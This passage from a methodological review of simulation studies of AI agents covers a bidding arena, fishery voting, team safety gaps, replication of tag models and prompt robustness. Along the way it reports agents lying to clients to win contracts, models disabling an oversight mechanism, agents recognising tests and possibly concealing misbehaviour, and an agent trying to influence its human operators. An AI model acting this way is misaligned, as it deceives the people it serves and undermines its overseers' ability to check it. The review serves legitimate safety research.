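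The comparison of the three paths is smaller than the rest of the study, with three models and ten scenarios, and every agent in it had permission to deceive. About 40% of turns on the "honest" path still contained a falsehood, and two models made more false claims per session than on the neutral path (5.3 and 5.4, compared with about 3.7). The paper interprets this increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty demands, but it defines the measure as a count of false claims.

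Deception also seemed to transfer better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of its contests after deception-guided evolution and 67% after honesty-guided evolution. If that means nine wins in one case and six in the other, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

The study lacks the comparison needed to tell whether competition is the cause. Researchers could keep the reflection step and remove the rival, or let the client check the bidders' claims. The study does establish that current models will often lie to win a contract without being told to. Two human experts checked a sample of 50 sessions, and their judgments agreed well with the automatic auditor's.

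### Laws for a shared fishery

GovSim is a family of simulations in which language-model agents fish from a shared lake and ruin it if they take too much. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws for the lake as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the resulting laws for 12 rounds.

After each harvest the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity. When the capacity is 100, the five agents can take 50 units per round indefinitely, and they need only 35, or seven each. In the harshest version the capacity falls to 56, which supports a harvest of 28, enough for four agents. Unless the group has savings, someone has to leave or starve.

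Rehm claims that self-government helps when fish are plentiful. He ran eight models with and without laws, using the same five seeds for each. With laws, 30 of the 40 communities lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 without laws. The p-value for this difference is 0.035 before correction for six comparisons and 0.211 after, so the abstract's unqualified claim that self-government helps is too strong. In the harshest version of the simulation, one community in 40 succeeded with laws and none did without them.

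Rehm attributes many of the failures to majority voting. Agents often proposed laws to remove members, but when the ballot named a victim, only 1.6% of these laws passed. To test this explanation, he let a single agent enact laws alone in the harshest version. Six of 40 communities then succeeded, compared with one under majority vote, but the difference isn't significant. Giving the community savings at the start, or letting the models reason for longer, raised the number to 11. Voting is probably part of the explanation, but the lone ruler also enacted fewer laws, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

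Rehm's clearest evidence comes from replaying a vote. He took one law from a log, varied when it would remove an agent and which effects the ballot listed, and showed it to the models repeatedly. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot listed no effects. Among 470 matched pairs of votes, 222 changed in favour of the delayed version and four changed the other way.

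Rehm then varied naming and timing separately. An immediate removal without a name still got only 15% approval, while a delayed one with a name got 32.6%, so both the delay and the missing name matter. This comparison can support a claim about mechanism because everything else on the ballot stayed the same.

In another set of ballots, he added one sentence to the prompt. When scarcity was worst, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time with no added sentence, 91% with a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% with one about self-interest. He concludes that there is almost no stable disposition to discover.

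In Emergence World, one of the simulated towns, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal and described it in her diary as an act of agency. If one sentence can move such votes by almost 90 percentage points, a single vote is very weak evidence about the model behind it.

### Teams and single agents

Two studies from late 2026 compared the same model working alone and in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams of well-behaved agents can make less safe choices than one agent. They had either a single agent or a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

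The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so meeting the 95% target means treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The builders therefore have to choose between cost and safety, which is scored as the share of sepsis cases caught. A second task, recommending news articles, involves a trade-off between getting views and avoiding misinformation.

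The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The single agent's lead over the team, in percentage points of the safety score, was as follows:

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |

With this many runs, luck can't explain the large gaps. But Mythos Preview has the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so we can't predict a model's gap on one task from its gap on another.

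Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They tested this by making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team, compared with 24 points for using a single agent. They also gave some single agents an extra safety reminder, to check that the teams weren't improving just because their prompts mentioned safety. This is strong evidence for their explanation on the sepsis task, but on the news task the same change raised the score by only 1.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent.

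A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Differences in these behaviours account statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task and 16% on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that these shares aren't causal, because the agents chose whether to test or fix anything. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score in advance. It had to quote evidence for every positive mark, but it may still have searched bad runs differently from good ones.

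*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent coordinating for everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, a coordinator using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team achieved 30% when its members could send each other messages and 7% when they couldn't.

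A coordinator and a team differ in the number of agents, but the coordinator also has everyone's requests in one place. A simulated clinic partly separates these two factors. With GPT-5.6-sol, the coordinator's lead over the team was 4 points when patients gave all their information in one call and 36 points when they gave it in pieces over several calls. For this model, scattered information appears to cause most of the team's shortfall. For Opus 5, the lead was 12 points in one case and 14 in the other, so something else must be responsible.

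Paliskara and colleagues studied teams of personal assistants that arrange group orders and bookings. They took runs in which the team had ignored a user's request and ran them again with nothing changed. With Opus 5, 45.5% of these failures became successes. The figure rose to 73.1% when the software stopped agents from completing an order before they had read their messages. The fix therefore accounts for only about 28 percentage points, but without the unchanged reruns, the whole 73.1% would have been attributed to it.

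The fix also changes how the failures can be interpreted, since much of what looks like disregard for other people is a problem with how the software delivers messages. In nearly all the runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's working text in time in only 47% to 67% of runs.

### Described and enacted choices

All of these designs go further than asking a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers to such questions are a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that supplies its information, memory and tools.

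They list four differences between questionnaires and agent settings. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that makes the moral issue obvious, while an agent may have to notice the issue among emails, files and chat messages. The questionnaire usually offers a few answers, whereas an agent can combine many small actions. An agent also sees the results of its actions and adjusts over many steps. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model processes a problem, for instance by making it plan or giving it a memory. Anyone who infers an agent's behaviour from questionnaire answers has to assume that none of these differences matters much.

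Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which access to tools raised a model's accuracy on questions about dates from 3.9% to 27.3%. This shows that agents can do more, but not that they have different goals. Much more relevant evidence comes from findings that models which refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, and that standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary. It shows that a model's answers can mislead about how it will act as an agent, but not that they always do.

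Rehm's fishery allows a rough test because it includes both live votes and replayed ballots. A replayed ballot resembles a questionnaire, since the model reads a fixed situation and gives one answer that has no consequences. In the live runs under the worst scarcity, laws to remove members passed 6.2% of the time when the preview named a victim and 34.1% when it showed no removal. In the replay, the corresponding shares of individual votes in favour were 8.3% and 54.7%. Passage rates and vote shares are different measures, but both were lower when the preview named a victim. Replayed ballots therefore seem reasonable for identifying which change matters, but doubtful for estimating the size of its effect.

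The argument applies less to the bidding arena than it might seem. A bid is made of words, so an agent that writes a false bid has actually lied to its client, whereas an agent that says it would copy itself to another computer has not done so. The arena still leaves out what happens after the contract is awarded, when a client would discover that the website is late.

In the team studies, agents write real code or use tools, and the researchers score the outcome directly. This mostly avoids the problem that a model may describe one action but take another. It doesn't establish that behaviour in one situation carries over to another, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat as a separate assumption. Mythos Preview, for example, was acting in both tasks, yet its behaviour in one did not predict its behaviour in the other.

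Greater realism also makes causes harder to identify. Emergence World has the longest runs and the richest surroundings of these designs, and its causes are the hardest to identify. Rehm's replayed ballots are the least lifelike part of his study but provide its clearest comparison. Because ballots take little compute, it makes sense to use them to find a possible cause, then use live runs to check that it still operates when agents act.

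### Models that recognise a test

Another problem is that agents may realise their world is simulated. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, and warn that a capable agent might then avoid whatever it expects the evaluators to dislike. Ofria's digital organisms did something similar without understanding anything, but a language model could do it by reasoning about who built the test and why.

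Realistic surroundings should make agents less likely to recognise that they are in a simulation, but they don't rule it out. Akkil and colleagues report that some agents recognised that other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with them. One agent, Mira, also began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, posting on a billboard to see whether she could influence them.

An agent that recognises it is in a simulation could behave better or worse as a result. It may behave better than usual if it thinks its safety is being tested, but it may set fire to a building if it thinks the town is a game and the fire will do no real harm. We therefore can't assume that agents behave worse in real use than in tests, or correct the crime counts by a fixed amount.

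Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest validating a test on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. If the test doesn't detect the misbehaviour, it isn't measuring what it should. But they point out that this check also assumes the models don't recognise the test and conceal their misbehaviour.

If agents in two arrangements of the same model are equally likely to suspect a test, comparing the arrangements may cancel out the effect of that suspicion. In the sepsis study, the agents may not be equally suspicious. The single agent sees the whole task, including two targets that it can't meet together, and might guess that it is being tested on whether it puts patients before money. A programmer who receives one module has less reason to think so, and part of the single agent's advantage could therefore come from recognising the test. The success of putting a safety lead in charge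 doesn't settle the matter, because that change might restore the advantage by giving one agent the same overall view. Researchers could find out by making the task look more or less like a test in both arrangements and measuring whether the gap changes.

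## How simulation studies are reported, replicated and tested for robustness

We need some confidence in a simulated result before we ask whether it applies to real AI. Verification means checking that the program matches its description. In a replication, someone else rebuilds the program from the description and compares the results. A robustness test changes details that shouldn't matter and checks whether the result changes. A study can pass one of these checks and fail another. Rerunning the original code reproduces any bugs in it, and a result that replicates exactly may still fail a robustness test.

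### Cooperation among agents with tags

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) looked for cooperation among agents that can't remember one another. Tit-for-tat can't work among such agents because it requires each player to remember its partner's last move.

Each of the model's 100 agents has a tolerance of zero or more and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1 that other agents can detect. In every generation, each agent meets a few others at random and donates to any whose tag differs from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation takes 0.1 points from the giver and gives the receiver 1 point. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the higher scorer gets an offspring. On average, one offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly altered tolerance.

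When each agent had three meetings per generation, the agents donated 73.6% of the time, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to others with similar enough tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity. They suggested that accents or hats of a particular colour might serve as tags among people.

The starting donation rate is easy to check by hand. Tags and tolerances start out as random numbers between 0 and 1. The gap *x* between two tags has the probability density 2(1 − *x*), and a random tolerance is at least *x* with probability 1 − *x*. The starting donation rate should therefore be the integral of 2(1 − *x*)² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3, and Riolo and colleagues report about 67%. This confirms the starting conditions and the basic donation rule, but it can't detect mistakes in later steps, such as reproduction.

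### Two rebuilds of the model

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model in two independent programs. The donation rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Meetings per generation | Original | First rebuild | Second rebuild | Rebuild with a different tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
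| 6 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

The first rebuild matched the original almost exactly at three meetings, the setting behind the headline result, but at two meetings it gave 42.6% and the original gave 4.3%. A comparison of the headline figure alone would have missed this difference. The second rebuild agreed closely with the first, so a coding error in either rebuild was an unlikely cause.

The cause was an ambiguity in the description, which gave the offspring to the higher scorer but didn't specify how to break ties. The rebuilds broke them at random. When Edmonds and Hales let the current agent win every tie, the results matched the original. Ties are probably common when agents meet only once or twice, since many agents then neither give nor receive anything. Breaking ties at random lets some tags spread by luck until enough agents share them to help one another.

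Riolo and colleagues had settled the question elsewhere in their paper, where they mention that the process can also represent learning, with each agent copying another only if the other scored higher. A reader rebuilding the evolutionary version could easily miss this.

### Why identical tags mattered

The tie rule made no difference to the headline figure, but an even smaller change did. In the original model, an agent donates if the gap between the tags is less than or equal to its tolerance. When Edmonds and Hales required the gap to be strictly less than the tolerance, donations fell to 0.0% for every number of meetings and every cost they tried.

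The two rules differ only when the gap exactly equals the tolerance. This almost never happens with random numbers, so the hand calculation gives 2/3 either way. But offspring usually inherit their parent's tag exactly, so the population soon fills with clones whose tags have a gap of zero. Under the original rule, even an agent with zero tolerance has to donate to its clones. Under the strict rule, it can take their donations and give nothing, so it outscores them and its descendants take over.

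Edmonds and Hales counted the donations in the model that did not go to clones and found almost none. A rough calculation supports this finding. Mutation gives about a tenth of the agents a new tag in each generation, so at most about 90% can be clones of one another, and both agents in a meeting will be clones at most about 81% of the time. The donation rate levelled off at 79%, just under that limit. The results in the original paper also pointed to this, since Riolo and colleagues reported that ten generations after a group became dominant, 97% of its members had the same tag.

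Two further experiments tested whether donation depended on identical tags or only similar ones. Edmonds and Hales first fixed every tolerance at zero, so that only clones could receive donations. With random tie-breaking, the donation rate was 75.3%, slightly higher than before. With the original tie rule it was 0.0%, because agents that never donate always tie, and so no clones appeared. They then restored tolerance and added very slight noise to each tag during copying, so that offspring resembled their parents without matching them exactly. The rate fell from 73.7% to 4.0%, which suggests that similar tags were not enough to sustain donation.

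Edmonds and Hales accordingly restated the finding to say that cooperation can arise without reciprocity if agents are compelled to donate to others with identical tags and groups of clones can copy themselves exactly. This still shows that such cooperation is possible, but it gives little support to the idea that people cooperate because they share an accent. The result may apply better to software, since people can copy a program exactly, though something would still have to compel the copies to help each other.

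Roberts and Sherratt raised a similar objection in *Nature*. When they let tolerance fall slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse its clones, the donation rate dropped to about 1.5%. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (2002), Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod granted that agents in their model always donate to others with identical tags.

No one has found a bug in the original program. The mistake was in the interpretation, and two people found it because they had to decide what every line of a new program should do. Edmonds and Hales conclude that nobody can trust the results of an unreplicated simulation. That seems about right for a model with thousands of generations and several interacting rules, but it is too strong for a model small enough to work through by hand, like the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

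### The order of events and the length of runs

Other rebuilds have run into many more ambiguities. In *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Radax and Rengs (2009) worked from the published text of a 1998 model by Epstein. Epstein, who also wrote *Why Model?*, didn't answer their request for help. The model's agents wander over a board of 900 squares and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects. It dies if its resources fall below zero and reproduces when it has enough.

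Radax and Rengs identified seven details that were unclear or that they wanted to test, such as whether a dead agent leaves the board at once or at the end of the round. With two options for each detail, there were 2⁷ = 128 versions of the model. They ran every version 30 times under each of two of Epstein's settings, for a total of 7,680 runs.

In the first setting, statistical tests rejected 127 of the 128 versions. In the only version that matched, all the agents move, then all play, then all reproduce, which contradicts Epstein's explicit statement that each agent finishes its turn before the next one starts. Seven versions matched the second setting, and no version matched both. Radax and Rengs suspect that Epstein used slightly different programs for the two settings.

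Epstein's main point, that cooperation can survive without memory or tags, held up. In the first setting, every version ended with more than 600 cooperators on the 900 squares. Stronger claims held up better in some versions than in others. In the second setting, Epstein had about eight cooperators for every defector, but defectors slightly outnumbered cooperators in some of the versions where agents act simultaneously. Switching between acting simultaneously and taking turns changed the numbers significantly in all 64 comparisons for each setting, whereas the choice of random-number generator made no difference.

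How long a simulation runs can matter as much as its rules. In Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms, 20 agents differ in how readily they cheat (boldness) and how readily they punish cheats they have seen (vengefulness). Punishing lowers the punisher's own score, so Axelrod added "metanorms", under which agents also punish anyone who lets a cheat off. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and a norm against cheating took hold every time. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) reports 1,000 runs of a million generations each, in which the norm usually collapsed in the long run.

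They used equations as well as simulation to explain why. Once cheating is rare, agents cheat only when nobody is likely to see it. An agent that fails to punish is then also unlikely to be caught, so vengefulness no longer gives an advantage. It declines, and cheating returns. Mutation can eventually move the population from any state to any other, so the starting conditions that Axelrod thought important stop mattering in the long run.

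The result was also sensitive to the payoffs. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm payoffs by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost every run, because frequent cheating kept vengefulness worthwhile.

A run of 100 generations can't show that a norm is stable. Galan and Izquierdo point out that nobody had the computing power for million-generation runs in 1986, but today they take little computing time. It isn't obvious that a million generations is the right length, since nothing in the model determines how long a generation lasts in human terms. The draft settings for Eicher's model of deceptive beliefs also stop at 100 generations, so the versions with mutation would be worth extending.

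### Changing only the wording

When the agents are language models, the prompt is part of the program, and researchers can write the same content in many ways. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of prompt format in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each agent that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table.

The 76-point difference in cooperation mentioned earlier came from games between two copies of GPT-5.2, which cooperated less with the list than with the prose. The same kind of change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating earns 3 points against that opponent and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have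 switched from cooperating on almost every move to defecting on almost every move.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative, but presenting the history of earlier moves differently usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. This pattern would have been hard to predict, and a researcher who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that layout has little effect on cooperation.

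Ye and colleagues write about simulations of human societies, where a shift in results caused by bullet points in the prompt is an artefact, because the people being simulated don't receive prompts. In alignment research, the language model is often the system being studied, and its sensitivity to formatting is part of its behaviour, since real users also write lists and tables. Even so, results from one prompt layout are not enough to conclude that GPT-5.2 is a cooperative model.

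Their second case is a simulation of echo chambers, in which 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation post and reply on a social network for 15 rounds. In the network where like-minded agents were least likely to start out as neighbours, 46% of the interaction was between agents on the same side. In two networks where they were slightly more likely to start out as neighbours, it was 54%. Whether most interaction stays within one side therefore depends on the starting network. Real networks also differ in this respect, so the result helps define which networks the claim applies to. When the researchers changed which agents held the best-connected positions, the share varied from 69% to 76%, which affects how strong the echo chamber is but not whether there is one.

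Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for organising such tests, called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). Eight of its items concern the simulation's design, including the choice of model, the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and the population size. Five concern presentation, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions. The researcher first states the claim and decides what would count as preserving it, then changes the simulation and classifies the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

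They also specify the stricter checks that stronger claims need. An exploratory study should at least show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism needs tests of the agents' descriptions, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment and the measurements. Policy advice needs the most thorough audit, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions. Checks should also be stricter when the simulation is more open-ended or the stakes are higher.

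This ordering is sensible, though its lowest step is stricter than necessary for showing that a behavior is possible. A single theft is enough to show that a Claude agent can steal, but the extra tests are necessary to support a claim that Claude agents tend to steal.

Testing every combination of the 13 items would be impractical. One item is the choice of model, and three options for each of the other 12 would give 531,441 combinations per model. Changing one item at a time needs only 25 conditions, or 3,000 runs with four models and 30 runs each, but would miss effects that appear only when items change together. Ye and colleagues don't expect researchers to test everything. They recommend starting with the item most directly related to the claimed mechanism, trying several alternatives for it, and using more than one family of models before generalising about "LLM agents".

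### Anecdotes and missing controls

Robustness tests help little if the original observation was picked from a long record because it made a good story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine signs to make new meanings. But 132 signs can form more than 17,000 ordered pairs, and one apt pair is hard to interpret without knowing how many meaningless ones she produced. She might also have been naming the water and then the bird.

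Herb Terrace, a psychologist who hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language, eventually documented every interaction and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Nobody had tested the mundane explanation that Nim kept signing until the food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues think much of the scheming research up to mid-2025 has similar weaknesses. They ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include proper control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid describing models in mental terms without good reason. They say they want better evidence because scheming could be a serious risk.

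In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal, told them to pursue it "at all costs", and then let them find out that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. This establishes that those models are able and willing to do so under that instruction. To find out whether they have any such tendency of their own, researchers need to test them in the same situation without the instruction, because otherwise they can't distinguish a model that schemes from one that simply does as it is told.

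Anecdotes are good evidence when people dispute whether a behaviour can happen at all, as with Ofria's digital organisms. But nobody doubted that Washoe made the two signs. The dispute was over what had led her to make them, and the same question applies to Mira's diary entry in Emergence World about voting for her own removal. AI researchers have a large advantage over the ape trainers because they can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change one thing.

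### Testing a mechanism by intervening

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) base a procedure called RePair on that advantage. They write the suspected cause as one sentence, add it to every agent's profile, and compare the result with an otherwise identical simulation without the sentence.

Before comparing candidate rules, the researchers run the simulated world without any of them to confirm that agents can do what the mechanism requires and that the outcome has room to rise or fall. They write automatic checks that the program ran as intended, and they also read the logs themselves. If they find a fault that the checks missed, they add a new check, repair the fault and repeat every affected run. Because no candidate rule is active at this stage, they can't tune the world to favour one. They then record which way they expect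 each rule to move the outcome, and test each rule with several models and several wordings of the same meaning.

A simulation of residential segregation measured the rate at which white households left minus the rate at which Black households left. An aversion to being in the minority widened this gap most consistently, and a preference for integration narrowed it most clearly. Across four simulated worlds, 12 of 23 rules had 90% intervals entirely on the predicted side of zero. If none of the rules had any effect, we would expect about one to do so.

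The logs can show that a rule worked for the wrong reason. One simulated world was based on experiments in which cooperation spreads from person to person. Some rules there changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did. The rules did change the outcome, but cooperation spreading between agents can't explain that first change.

Liu and colleagues tested five rules in a game about contributing to a common pool, using 268 combinations of model and wording. The number of combinations needed depended on the question. Eight were enough to identify the strongest rule reliably, but even with 40, conclusions about the rules' effects from resampled data matched those from the full data only 80.4% of the time, because some effects were close to zero. For one rule, a dislike of unequal outcomes, some wordings raised contributions and others lowered them.

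Adding a sentence about a motive tests how a model behaves when told to have that motive, which it may not have otherwise. When an alignment claim is about the model's own behaviour, it usually makes more sense to remove the suspected cause, such as the rival in the bidding study, than to tell the model to have a motive.

### What a good report contains

Most of the trouble with the tag model and Epstein's model began with incomplete descriptions. Modellers in ecology and other fields have a standard format for these, called ODD, for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models*, published its second update. The guidance reproduced in *ODD 2020 Protocol* (2025) has seven elements:

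1. the model's purpose, and the patterns that will show whether it serves that purpose
2. the entities, their variables and the scales of space and time
3. the processes and the order in which they happen
4. the design concepts, such as how agents learn or sense their surroundings
5. the starting state
6. any outside data
7. the details of each process

Radax and Rengs would have learned from the third element when dead agents leave the board, and Edmonds and Hales should have learned from the seventh how to break ties. The format describes the model but not the experiments run on it. For those, Grimm (2020), in *Describing simulation experiments*, recommends a separate section on calibration, experiments and analysis.

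Authors should also release the code, and the 2020 update encourages them to point from the description to the relevant parts of it. Readers need the code to settle details like the tie rule, and they need the description to check whether the program does what was intended. Knight and colleagues relied on surviving programs to rerun Axelrod's second tournament decades later, and have now put the strategies into an open software library. Studies of language models should also include the full prompts, the exact model version and complete logs, since the logs may be the only evidence left if a company withdraws the model.

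A reader also needs to know how many runs there were and what the authors counted as one observation. Ye and colleagues treated each of their 30 runs per condition as one observation. Thirty ten-round games between two players contain 600 moves, but the moves within a game aren't independent, so each game should count as one observation. If both players always cooperate in half of the games and always defect in the other half, counting games gives a standard error of 9 percentage points for the cooperation rate, while counting moves gives 2, which is too small.

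Studies should report a measure of spread with each average. In one of Epstein's settings, cooperators take over in some runs and die out in others, so the average number of cooperators describes neither outcome. Dropping the worst runs, as Leike and colleagues did with their gridworld agents, hides this kind of difference between runs.

A report should also include the settings where the effect fails. Riolo and colleagues published the donation rates for one and two meetings, where their agents hardly cooperated. Edmonds and Hales discovered the tie rule by comparing those rates with the ones from their rebuild. If Riolo and colleagues had reported only the settings where agents cooperated, the rebuild would have appeared to match.

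Researchers can verify code with little effort by comparing its output with a known answer, and they can publish the comparison. Examples of known answers include the starting donation rate of 2/3 and the formula for the initial share of deceptive beliefs in Eicher's model. The known answer can also be that a change has no effect. In the first of Epstein's settings that Radax and Rengs rebuilt, agents never die of old age, so their age at birth can't affect the results. Changing it produced a significant difference in 3 of 64 tests, close to the 3.2 expected by chance at the 5% level, so the program behaved as it should.

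Authors should correct for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, anyone who ran those 64 tests and reported the three significant results would be reporting three effects that don't exist. Correcting can remove a result's significance, as it did for Rehm's claim about self-government in the fishery.

A statement of scope tells readers which claims a study's authors are prepared to defend. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, customers, funders and regulators to study benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In the simulation, keeping a benchmark's questions private narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They list their structural choices,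 such as dividing capability into six dimensions, and warn that these choices partly define the gap they measure.

They also ran the simulation in two modes. One uses fixed rules and takes little enough compute to run many times, so they rely on it for statistics. The other uses language models and has fewer runs, so they use it mainly to read the agents' reasoning and to check that the results agree in direction with those of the first mode. Readers can therefore see which evidence supports each statement.

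Replicators need to report their work as carefully as the original authors, because a failed replication may be their own fault. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for paying people to repeat AI safety studies, recommends contacting the original authors when something doesn't work and trying to isolate the reason. If the result appears only in small models, for example, that is itself a finding. If the reason remains unknown, they should describe what they tried and say that they can't tell what the failure implies.

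## Whether the model resembles the real system

A simulation can pass every check in the previous section and still give no evidence about real AI. It must also resemble the real system, but only in the features that produce the result. An aircraft model in a wind tunnel needs the right outer shape, but it doesn't need seats. The same model would be useless for finding out how quickly passengers can leave the cabin, because the seats affect how quickly they can move.

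Philosophers, including Wendy Parker, ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, meaning that people can rely on it to answer a particular question even if it gets others wrong. The off-switch gridworld is adequate for showing that a reward can favour disabling an off switch, but not for estimating how often a coding assistant would disable one, because that depends on what the assistant learned in training, which the gridworld leaves out. Alignment researchers have no established theory to identify which features matter, so they have to argue for each one separately.

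### Reproducing a pattern without its cause

People often argue that a simulation resembles the real system because it can produce the same pattern. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) calls this ability generative sufficiency. It distinguishes this from mechanism plausibility, which requires some reason to think that the simulation's parts and their interactions correspond to the ones that produce the pattern in reality.

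Their example, from the philosopher Carl Craver, is a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Sliding one stick along the other adds lengths, and adding logarithms multiplies numbers, so the sticks give the same answers as a person doing multiplication. Only harder problems would reveal that the sticks work differently, because people take longer when the numbers have more digits, while the sticks take the same time and lose the last few digits.

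A model with the wrong mechanism can predict well as long as conditions stay the same. A barometer helps forecast a storm, but moving its needle won't stop one. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers can check such a model's predictions against what happens, but need a plausible mechanism to judge the effect of a new intervention. Alignment claims are often about new interventions on systems that nobody has built, so it is rarely enough for a simulation to reproduce an observed pattern.

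Language models can also reproduce a real system's behavior merely because their training text describes it. Agents that overfish a simulated lake may be responding to the scarcity of fish, or they may be repeating familiar accounts of overfishing from that text.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews how researchers validate simulations of society that use language models. According to Zhao and colleagues, the review found that recent evaluations rely on some form of believability. In a typical test, people read the agents' conversations and judge whether a human wrote them. A convincing conversation is good evidence about how the agents write, but weak evidence about why a group of them cooperates or splits into factions. In their own review, Zhao and colleagues found that papers often use evidence about single agents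 to support claims about a whole population.

Resemblance to people matters less when the study is about AI agents. Researchers can learn about Claude from Claude agents in a simulated town even if those agents don't behave like humans. Resemblance still matters when the simulation includes people, such as the customers and regulators in Dave and colleagues' market for AI models.

### Realistic agents in unrealistic surroundings

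A simulation that uses the real AI system as its agent can still fail to resemble the real setting, because the agent's surroundings also affect the result. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) makes this argument about simulations of human society. The same group of people can behave very differently under another voting rule, pricing system or recommendation algorithm. Suppose a platform wants to know what happens if it shows misinformation to fewer users. A simulation in which agents only exchange messages has no recommendation algorithm to change, so the researcher may instead add an instruction to the prompt and measure its effect.

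One experiment's environment lacked the problem that the researchers wanted to study. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) put 540 language-model agents into groups of four that shared a stock of materials for eight periods. In one condition, each agent also had a reserve of 50 units, used 20 units per period to operate, and left the game permanently if its reserve ran out. Operating for all eight periods required 160 units, so an agent had to withdraw at least (160 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period to survive.

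After the game, the agents stated how much they would withdraw for each level of withdrawals by the others. None was a free rider, whereas about 30% of people are in a similar test. But the program granted every withdrawal in full, even from an empty stock, and each agent's survival depended only on its own withdrawals. Taking more therefore could not harm the other agents, so there was no way to free-ride. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents with reserves ran out because they withdrew only 13.4 units per period on average, and this restraint did not help the others.

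Someone reading only the prompts and the agents' answers could easily have mistaken this for cooperation in a shared dilemma. Downes and colleagues found and reported the fault in their own program. They suggest the agents followed the dilemma in the description instead of the payoffs in the code, though the experiment can't rule out other explanations.

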